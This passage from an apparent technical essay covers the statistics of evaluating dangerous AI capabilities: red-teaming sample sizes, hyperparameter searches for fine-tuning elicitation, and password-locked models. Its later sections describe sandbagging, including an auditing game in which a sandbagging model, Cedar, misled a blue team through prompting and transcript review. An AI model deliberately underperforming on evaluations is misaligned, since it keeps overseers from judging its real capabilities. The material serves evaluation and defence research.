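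The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the "half as often" assumption. If an acceptable model never misbehaves, 459 clean prompts are enough at the 1% rate, instead of 915. Few developers could say which assumption fits their model.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who think them nearly worthless. If the dangerous rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides about 1.4 times as much evidence for safety as a single harmful output provides against it, when both are used to compare the same two rates. If the dangerous rate is below roughly 0.13%, the single harmful output provides more. But these comparisons only concern how often a model misbehaves. One reproduced success is enough to show that someone can make it misbehave at all.

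### What counts as one attempt?

All these formulas need an accurate value of n, which is easy to inflate. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt. The messages are not independent, because a misunderstanding of the model at the start can spoil everything that follows. A second attempt requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

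By this count, most red-teaming exercises are very small. If five independent teams all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a similar team would succeed less than 45% of the time. With ten failed teams, the bound falls to 26%. If the teams had trained together or read the same guide to breaking models, they would tend to fail for the same reasons, and the bound would be misleadingly low.

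Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. In the extreme case, all rewordings of a template succeed or fail together. If the 520 prompts are 26 templates with 20 rewordings each, the evaluator has in effect made 26 independent attempts, and her upper bound is 11% instead of 0.57%. Kaur cautions that the formula is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters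 directly when the correlation is substantial.

It can be hard to recover n from a published result. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, as quoted by Kaur, reports that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The card therefore can't be used to calculate the rate per response, which is more useful because users receive responses.

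### The need for a positive control

To use Kaur's ratio, an evaluator must know q₁, the chance that her procedure succeeds on a model that has the capability. She can estimate it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. She runs the same procedure on it and counts how often she finds what she knows is there. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting success rate. (Researchers have measured such rates on models with deliberately hidden capabilities, a subject for a later section.)

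A handful of control models gives only a rough estimate of q₁. If a search finds the capability in nine of ten independent controls, the natural estimate is 90%, but the data are compatible with values down to about 61%. If the search never raises a false alarm, one failed search on the new model lowers the probability that it has the capability from 50% to 9% when q₁ is 90%, but only to 28% when q₁ is 61%.

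The controls must also resemble the new model. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, may resist a procedure that works well on a control that doesn't sandbag. The measured q₁ is then too high for the new model, and the failed search is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The other rate, q₀, is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator needs models already known to be acceptable. Kaur advises using an upper bound on q₀, which errs on the side of caution.

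Kaur acknowledges other limitations. The mathematics is elementary and rests on a result from 1983. The calculations assume independent attempts with a constant success rate and a fixed rule for scoring harm, and the harm rates they use are assumptions drawn from sparse published estimates. Kaur also says the limits on rare harms would have to change if someone showed that adaptive testing needs fewer attempts than the 1/p scaling implies.

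### A null result from a biology laboratory

A randomised trial of language models in a real laboratory shows how much uncertainty can remain after months of careful work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

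Four people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

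The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. They call the trial underpowered. At the success rate they saw, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 17% of novices finishing instead of 6.6%.

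Other measurements in the same trial suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, the growing of living cells, its success rate was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the other group. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the results were in, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have, since they had only four hours of training and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, or of what people could do with additional software around the models.

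Whether this result is reassuring depends on how much help would be too much. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to set the smallest worrying effect in advance, for example a fivefold improvement, and recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting it. When a study finds no significant difference, they want an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within limits set beforehand. With a fivefold limit, the laboratory trial is fairly good news about novices using mid-2025 models, but its interval extends to 2.62, so it does not rule out a doubling.

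### Learning from findings that turn up only once

The methods so far use only the count of successes. Failed attempts contain more information, and software testers have found a way to use some of it. They often look for security holes by fuzzing, in which a program feeds millions of automatically generated inputs to the software and checks for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a rainforest they have yet to see.

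Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate, which depends on the species seen exactly once. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path, the sequence of steps that an input triggers inside the software. If f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of n inputs has triggered, then

estimated chance that the next input triggers a new path = f₁/n

To see why, pick any of the n inputs and imagine that it had come last. It would have discovered a new path only if no other input triggered that path, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on an image-processing library for twelve hours. It generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths turned up only once, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. After another twelve hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. An input that exposes an unknown bug would also trigger a new path, so Böhme uses the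 estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes such a bug.

For independent inputs, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound on crashes, about 5 in 100 million after the first twelve hours. The Good–Turing estimate adds a measure of how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. An AI evaluator could sort 100 failed runs by the strategy the model tried. If 12 strategies appeared only once, about 12% of further runs should use a strategy she has not seen. METR's procedure allows evaluators to stop while new kinds of failure are still appearing, and with this estimate readers would at least know how often they were appearing.

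The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same fixed distribution, but good searches adapt to what they find. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it, so the chance of finding a particular bug grows as the campaign goes on. Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to be orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and his colleagues proposed new estimators that account for the adaptation.

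A red-teamer who keeps refining the prompts that nearly worked is searching adaptively too. She may learn from her first fifty failures what she needs for the fifty-first attempt, in which case an estimate based on those failures will overstate the model's safety.

The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. The hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of a program and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of a discovery comes out above 10, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

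### Other tasks and other configurations

Even a correct bound covers only tasks like the ones in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that if a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, an evaluator can predict a similar score on further questions from the same set, but real attackers do not draw their tasks from it. In Kaur's extreme case, a model is harmful only on a certain kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of what users send. Such a model will almost certainly show no harm in the test and then cause harm in use.

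Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is limited evidence that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because most of the chatbot users were not attackers. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still resemble what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a direct comparison.

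The bound also applies only to the configuration tested. Three thousand failures on a plain question don't show how often the model would succeed with a scaffold or after fine-tuning. To bound the success rate in untested configurations, the evaluator has to sample configurations, and all three thousand attempts count as a sample of one.

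## How many training configurations are enough?

Sampling many configurations is best understood for fine-tuning, because most of its settings are numbers and engineers have spent years learning how to search them, a process they call hyperparameter search. Evaluators use the same methods to look for the settings that make a model most dangerous, rather than the most accurate ones engineers usually want.

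### How a hyperparameter search works

The evaluator first chooses a search space, meaning the hyperparameters she will vary and a range for each. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) varied five hyperparameters when they fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a small language model. The learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001, the number of passes through the data from 1 to 4, and the batch size (the number of examples processed between updates) from 16 to 64. They also varied the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, and the dropout, the share of the network switched off at random at each training step.

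She then chooses a sampling distribution, which determines how often each value comes up. Suppose fine-tuning works only with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00002. This window covers about 1% of the range above on an ordinary scale, but 10% on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase gets equal weight. Each sample is therefore about ten times as likely to fall in this window if she samples on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual practice for learning rates.

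The search algorithm picks the configurations to try. In a grid search, the evaluator lists a few values for each hyperparameter and runs every combination, so five values for each of five hyperparameters require 3,125 runs. In a random search, the evaluator draws each configuration independently from the sampling distribution. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain why random search usually does better. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests only three values of it in nine runs, whereas nine random trials test nine. When they trained small image classifiers with seven hyperparameters, eight random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four hyperparameters mattered much for any set of images, and these varied between sets, so nobody could have designed the right grid beforehand.

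Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. It fits a statistical model to the scores, predicts the score of each untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is, and tries the one with the greatest expected improvement over the best score yet. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an older and more complicated kind of network, and got significantly better results with sequential methods of this sort. These methods work when configurations similar to a good one also score fairly well. If every score so far is zero, the scores give no indication of which configurations are more promising, and the search does little better than chance.

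The evaluator needs a stopping rule. She may fix the number of trials in advance, stop when the money runs out, or stop after a run of trials without improvement. The last rule risks ending the search too early when good settings are rare. If one configuration in a thousand is better than her best so far, 30 more random trials will fail to find one 97% of the time.

### What random search guarantees

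Let a be the share of the search space in which the model reaches the danger threshold T, weighted by the sampling distribution. As with repeated attempts at a task, n independent trials all miss this region with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so

P(at least one trial lands in the region) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The formula holds for any number of hyperparameters and however jagged the scores are.

| Independent random trials | Smallest region hit with 95% probability | Chance of hitting a region that fills 0.1% of the space |
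|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

With 59 trials, an evaluator has a 95% chance of trying at least one configuration from the best 5% of the space. Each sweep in TamperBench, a benchmark described in a later section, uses 40 trials, which gives the same chance of trying one from the best 7.2%. If a configuration in the best region reaches its true strength only 80% of the time, the evaluator should replace *a*, the region's share of the space, with 0.8*a*, which raises the 59 trials to 74.

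"The best 5%" refers to rank. Her best score is probably at or above the 95th percentile of all the scores in the space, but she can't tell from this how much higher the top scores are.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on network attacks, with T at 50%, and varies four hyperparameters. The model reaches 70% only if the learning rate falls in one particular tenth of its logarithmic range, the training length is in the top fifth of its range, and the evaluator uses one particular batch size out of four and one particular schedule out of five for lowering the learning rate. None of these conditions is unusual by itself, but only 0.1% of the space (1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/5) meets all four. Everywhere else the model scores between 5% and 30%.

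After 59 trials, there is a 94% chance that she has missed the region. If she has, she will report a best score of about 30%, and she can truthfully add that she has probably tried one of the best 5% of configurations. At $50 a run, those trials cost $2,950. A 95% chance of finding the region would take about 3,000 trials and cost about $150,000. If she had sampled the learning rate on a linear scale, with the good window described earlier, the region would shrink to 0.01% of the space and she would need about 30,000 trials for the same chance.

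An adversary might also search the same space at random. By the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts, the evaluator needs 1,678 failed trials to be 95% confident that the adversary's chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials is below 10%. The adversary may also do better than random search, for example by starting from settings that worked on a similar model.

The formula applies only to settings inside the search space. If the model needs 5,000 training steps and the range stops at 1,000, then a is zero and every trial will fail. Widening the range solves this but makes the good region a smaller share of the space. When Bergstra and Bengio added choices about how to prepare the images, they needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the earlier grid searches consistently. With 64 or more trials, though, they found better models than the narrower search had.

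On one easy image dataset, four or eight trials often did as well as much larger searches. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that random search had solved the problem, assuming it had not missed "a tiny region of significantly better performance". An engineer who wants a good classifier can accept that assumption, because missing the region would only make the classifier somewhat less accurate. But an evaluator trying to show that a model is safe can't accept it, because a dangerous capability might appear only in such a region.

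The guarantee also requires independent trials, so it does not cover Bayesian optimisation, where each choice depends on earlier scores. She can get some of the benefits of both random and adaptive search by running 59 random trials first and then letting the software adapt.

### Tuning curves

An evaluator who has finished a search would like to know how much a longer one would add. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, asked researchers to publish what others now call a tuning curve, which plots the expected best score against the number of trials. The scores from one random search are enough to draw it. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) the share that scored strictly less than v. The best of n trials is v or less with probability F(v)ⁿ, so

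expected best of n trials = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ], summed over the observed scores v

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 training configurations for each of two programs that sort sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple method, did better on average with fewer than ten configurations, but a neural network overtook it with more. A researcher who stopped after five would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tried all 50.

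A tuning curve nearly always flattens, because the formula can't give a value above the highest score observed. The curve would flatten even if much better configurations existed, so a flat curve doesn't show that the search is finished. Dodge and colleagues point this out and make no claim about searches longer than the one they ran.

The formula's estimate is also too low near the end of the curve. Suppose 49 of 50 trials score 20% and one scores 40%. The formula gives an expected best of 32.7% for 50 trials, because it treats a new search as 50 draws with replacement from the old results, which miss the one good configuration 36% of the time. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is biased, finds that it is too low more often than too high, and derives an unbiased alternative. An evaluator who wants to avoid understating a model's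 capability should use the unbiased estimate.

Neither estimate shows how far chance could have moved the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared two types of network on two samples of 25 trials, and one type eventually overtook the other in only one of the samples. Their 2023 paper therefore gives the first valid confidence bands for tuning curves. The band contains the whole median curve with the stated probability for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as trials are independent.

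For a safety claim, the upper edge of the band matters most, but it is informative only for searches much shorter than the one the evaluator ran. To bound the median result of searches up to k trials long with 80% confidence, an evaluator needs about 6.25 × k trials. With 59 trials, she can bound searches of up to nine trials, and for anything longer the upper limit is the highest possible score. A useful upper limit on a 59-trial search would take about 370 trials.

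### Extrapolating to the best reachable score

To go further, an evaluator has to assume something about configurations she has not tried. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, propose an assumption that they could test. Imagine the scores as a landscape over the search space, with the best configuration at the top of a smooth hill. Close to the top, the score falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the configurations within a small gap g of the best score y* fill an ellipsoid. Its volume gives

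share of the space that scores at least y* − g ∝ g^(γ/2)

Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of directions in which the score drops appreciably away from its maximum. It determines how quickly a random search approaches that maximum. Halving the remaining gap takes about twice as many trials if γ is 2, and eight times as many if γ is 6. Lourie and colleagues add normally distributed noise to account for random variation between training runs. An evaluator can fit the resulting curve to her trials to estimate y* with a confidence interval. The top of that interval would be an upper bound on the best average score in the search space, which comes close to the bound on C that ordinary searches cannot provide.

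They trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings, including fine-tuning DeBERTaV3. The formula fitted well in all three, and the hill contained 34% to 57% of the configurations. They then extrapolated from only 48 trials. The bands from the 2023 method became uninformative after about eight trials, while the new ones stayed informative beyond all 48. The new bands also contained the true curve wherever the older ones did.

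The extrapolation requires independent trials, a search space that contains the best configuration, and scores that vary smoothly near the top with noise of constant size. The search must also have already reached the region around the best configuration, and the researcher judges by eye where that region begins.

A capability that appears abruptly would probably break the last condition. In the invented example, 48 trials have a 95% chance of missing the region where the model scores 70%. The evaluator would then fit the curve to the lower scores and might conclude that the best reachable score is between 28% and 33%. The fit could look excellent, because scores outside that region may vary smoothly. But the mathematics applies once a search gets close to the optimum, which would take thousands of trials here.

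*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, from an experiment comparing two places to put a standard component in a language model. The expected curve appeared readily with one design, but with the other, many trials clustered around a second, worse peak, and the curve appeared only among the very best of several hundred trials. Someone who had run only 20 trials could easily have fitted the curve to the wrong peak.

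Sometimes the jump comes from how evaluators score the task. Suppose an attack has ten steps and all of them must work. As the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 35%. Most configurations would then score zero on a modest set of tasks, leaving no trend to fit. An evaluator can instead count completed steps or measure the probability the model assigns to correct solutions, since both change gradually. But this helps only if the gradual measure predicts the final result. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier research in which models with the same loss had about the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. That correspondence breaks when the training data changes, as it does when an evaluator tries several fine-tuning datasets.

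In the same study, the share of configurations that came within a small fixed distance of the best loss grew from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. By the random-search formula, a 95% chance of hitting such a configuration takes 37 trials for the smaller model and ten for the larger one. If the trend continues, general performance in today's much larger models may be fairly easy to tune. But the study measured only how well models predict ordinary text during their initial training, and the settings that are good for this may not bring out one rare skill.

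### Conclusions that tuning reversed

In one clear case from language modelling, poor tuning made a model look weak. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two newer designs that had beaten it in published comparisons. These were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The paper compared them on perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

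| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity in the retest by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The old design, the LSTM, went from last place to first. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier models had 24 to 54 million parameters, while those in the retest had 24 million. Tuning also doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Melis and colleagues had refined how they built the networks. They think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively. Anyone who had taken 69.0 as the best an LSTM could do would have been wrong by more than ten points.

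Melis and colleagues tuned hyperparameters with Bayesian optimisation, running about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They defined a neighbourhood around the best settings that covered 15–25% of each hyperparameter's range. Nearly all settings inside it came within 3 points of the best perplexity, and results worsened quickly outside it. With six hyperparameters and a width of 20%, such a neighbourhood fills 0.2⁶ of the space, or one part in 15,625. If nothing outside it were as good, 1,500 random trials would have had a 9% chance of landing in it, and a 95% chance would have required about 47,000 trials. Bayesian optimisation needed far fewer because scores improved gradually as the settings approached the neighbourhood, but a capability that appears abruptly would not provide those intermediate improvements to guide the search.

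Poor tuning can also hide a regularity. AI researchers use scaling laws to predict how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow, and several had concluded that these laws are unreliable for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 configurations at each model size. They saw no law with four and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was clearly visible with 64, and their estimate of it was accurate with 256. Most researchers had tried too few configurations to see the law in small models.

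### The choice of training optimiser

Many searches don't vary the training optimiser, although it is an important choice. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch of examples. Adam also keeps running averages of earlier updates and gives each weight its own step size. AdamW, a variant of Adam, is a common default for fine-tuning language models. Melis and colleagues varied many other settings but used Adam throughout.

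If a search uses only one optimiser, any guarantee applies only to that optimiser, and a comparison with few trials can favour the wrong one. Suppose optimiser A brings a model to 40% over half of its range of settings, while optimiser B brings it to 55% over 2% of its range. With five random trials each, A will probably score higher, because B has only a 10% chance of finding one of its good settings. With 150 trials each, B scores higher 95% of the time. The two text classifiers of Dodge and colleagues switched rank for a similar reason.

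Some reversals follow from mathematics alone. Gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, becomes plain gradient descent when the momentum is zero. Melis and colleagues note that Adam with one setting is very close to RMSProp, an older optimiser. A fully tuned optimiser must do at least as well as any optimiser it contains as a special case. If the special case does clearly better in an experiment, the experimenter has not tuned the general one enough.

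Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, included the optimiser in their search, training image classifiers with gradient descent, Adam or Adadelta. They then estimated how much each hyperparameter influenced the result. For accuracy on the main task, the optimiser's importance was 0.36, while batch size, learning rate and momentum each had 0.03 or less. They also added a few altered images to the training data to teach the classifier a hidden, unrelated task. For this hidden task, the optimiser's importance was only 0.05, about the same as that of batch size and learning rate.

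An evaluator who uses only one optimiser could therefore miss a lot of general performance but little of some narrow skill. However, these figures come from three optimisers and one set of small images, and they may differ for a language model that is learning to write attack code.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also searched for settings that made hidden tasks harder to learn. With these settings, attackers had to alter three to five times as much training data to plant a hidden task, yet accuracy on the main task fell only slightly. Two configurations can thus score almost the same on a general test but differ several-fold in how readily the model learns a particular skill. An evaluator who tunes for general performance and then tests only the top scorer for dangerous capabilities may have picked the wrong configuration. Evaluators should instead score every trial on the dangerous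 task itself, or on a close proxy.

### Stopping weak trials early

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so engineers often stop unpromising trials early, which is called trial pruning. In one method, successive halving, they start many trials, train each one briefly, keep the best fraction (often a third, despite the name), and train those for longer.

| Round | Trials still running | Training time each has had by the end of the round |
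|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units |
| 4 | 3 | 27 units |
| 5 | 1 | 81 units |

If surviving trials continue from where they left off, the whole search takes 297 units of training. Running all 81 trials to the end would take 6,561, or 22 times as much.

The saving depends on early scores predicting late ones. Suppose 5% of configurations lead to a dangerous capability, but the model shows no sign of it until it has trained for 40 units. With 81 random trials, an evaluator has a 98% chance of starting at least one of these configurations. But only one trial runs past 27 units, so only that trial can reveal the capability. If the late learners look just like the rest until then, she has a 5% chance of seeing it. If other configurations improve early, her chance is even lower. Reporting 81 trials would therefore overstate how thoroughly she had searched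 for a capability that appears late.

Hyperband reduces this danger by running successive halving several times with different numbers of trials and amounts of pruning. One version starts many trials and prunes hard, while another starts only a few and runs them all to the end. In this example, five trials run to the end have a 23% chance of including a late learner. That is better than 5%, but far below the 98% you would calculate from the number of trials started.

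When pruning makes trials compete, whether one trial continues depends on how the others score, so the confidence bands for tuning curves no longer apply. Lourie and colleagues (2023) suggest setting the score a trial must reach at each stage before the search begins. This makes the trials independent again and lets the evaluator draw a valid curve, but only for the pruned search, which still leaves out trials that would have improved late.

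The evaluator can check the pruning with little extra compute by picking some of the pruned trials at random and letting them finish. If she finishes 20 and none reaches the threshold, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of the pruned trials would have reached it. In the example above, up to 11 of the 80 configurations she stopped could still be dangerous.

Short training can mislead even without pruning. Melis and colleagues fell just short of the best published result on one of their three datasets. They thought this was most likely because they had trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as long as the record holders.

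### Picking the best of many noisy trials

So far the danger has been that a search finds too little. It can also make a model look better than it is, as in the earlier example of picking the best of twenty prompts. If n configurations all have the same true score μ, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

expected best score ≈ μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.2 for 40 trials. If the true score is 30% and the evaluator uses 100 tasks, σ is 4.6 points. The best of 40 identical configurations will then score about 40%.

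Tuning on the test set is a serious fault when a researcher claims to have built a better model, and textbooks forbid it. But an evaluator who wants to show that a model stays below a threshold T errs on the cautious side by doing so, because luck inflates her best score. If that score is 40% and T is 50%, the true scores of the configurations she tried are probably below 40%. The drawback is false alarms, which may lead a developer to pay for safeguards that the model does not need.

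The inflation may also be modest in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random configurations and picked the winner twice, once by its score on a separate validation set, as textbooks advise, and once by its score on the test set itself. They recorded how much higher the test score was when they used the test set to pick the winner.

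It raised scores on every benchmark. But on the two image benchmarks, both methods chose the same configuration in more than 40% of runs, so there was nothing to gain in those runs. In 20 of the 24 combinations of network and benchmark in the main analysis, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. However, Fregonara and colleagues had thousands of examples for each benchmark, while tests for dangerous capabilities often have a few dozen tasks. Having fewer tasks makes scores noisier and the inflation larger.

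An evaluator should also distinguish two kinds of luck. A model may happen to get tasks that suit it, in which case its advantage will disappear on new tasks. Or the training run may have gone well because of the random starting weights or the order of the examples. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new random starts, the original results were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Those results are inflated for an engineer who needs a reliable recipe, but an adversary can train ten times and keep the best weights, so a model that is better because of a lucky run still counts towards C. To tell the two kinds of luck apart, the evaluator should test the same weights on new tasks, without retraining.

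Noise can also lead an evaluator to underestimate a model's dangerous capability. Suppose one of 40 configurations has a true score of 45% and the rest have 30%. If each is tested on 100 tasks, one of the weaker configurations will score highest about one time in six. If the evaluator then follows the usual advice and reports only the winner's score on fresh tasks, she will report about 30%, even though she had already found a configuration with a true score of 45%. She can reduce this risk by retesting the top five or ten configurations on fresh tasks, not just the winner.

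A lucky score also doesn't make up for a search that was too small. The inflation depends on how noisy the scores are, not on the size of the elicitation gap, which comes from the configurations nobody tried. In the invented example with the 0.1% region, luck might lift the best score from 30% to about 40%, which is still below the threshold and 30 points short of what the model can do.

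## Which methods recover capabilities known to be hidden?

None of these calculations estimates how often an evaluator's search would find a dangerous capability that is present. To estimate this rate, q₁ in Kaur's formula, she needs positive controls, which are models known to have a capability that they don't show by default.

Natural examples are scarce. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that researchers know of only a few cases where a model had a skill that prompting failed to bring out, so they built their own. A password-locked model performs well on a task if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The people who built the model use the password to measure its full score, and the testers try to reach that score without it:

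recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a tester who gets it to 50% has recovered 75% of the difference. Recovery can exceed 100% if the tester's method also improves the model in ways the password doesn't.

*Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, argues for studying such models to learn how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer who hid this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

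Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, could also arise without anyone planning it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer's superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse requests may lead it to give poor answers instead of openly refusing.

### Prompting

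Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method, and it works on some locked models. Hofstätter and colleagues tested it on ordinary password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones, which are harder to unlock because their internal activity also changes when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. One plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a program has to be right on every line.

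In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model had a hidden capability. Real evaluators don't know this, so Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They could also compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be honest.

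Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three performed at or near their full ability, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument, to mislead the blue team.

The blue team misjudged four of the five models. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at 25% for Cedar, which was a sandbagger, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger, partly because prompting had raised its score on the hacking exercises by eight points. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each honest model.

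Most of the mistakes came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including some that should not have helped an honest model, such as Bible verses. But these irrelevant prompts often raised honest models' scores as much as the serious ones did, and Cedar gained less from prompting than some honest models. One honest model, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger, so the team expected too much of it and found its weak performance suspicious.

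The probes gave a better indication, showing strong signs of deception in Cedar across many tasks. But the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them, partly because double negatives also triggered the probes.

Cedar is the worrying case for an evaluator who wants to certify that a capability is absent. It had most of the ability of a model with 70 billion parameters but performed like one with 8 billion. In weeks of work, a skilled team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and could not raise its scores much with prompts.

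### Training on correct solutions

Fine-tuning usually does much better, and often needs very little data. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred correct answers, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

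They also found two conditions under which fine-tuning fell short, however many demonstrations they used. One was that the model could not imitate the demonstrations well. On the task of explaining errors, training on reference answers left the model far below its full score. Training on answers written in the style the model uses when unlocked closed the gap, but an evaluator without the password has no such answers.

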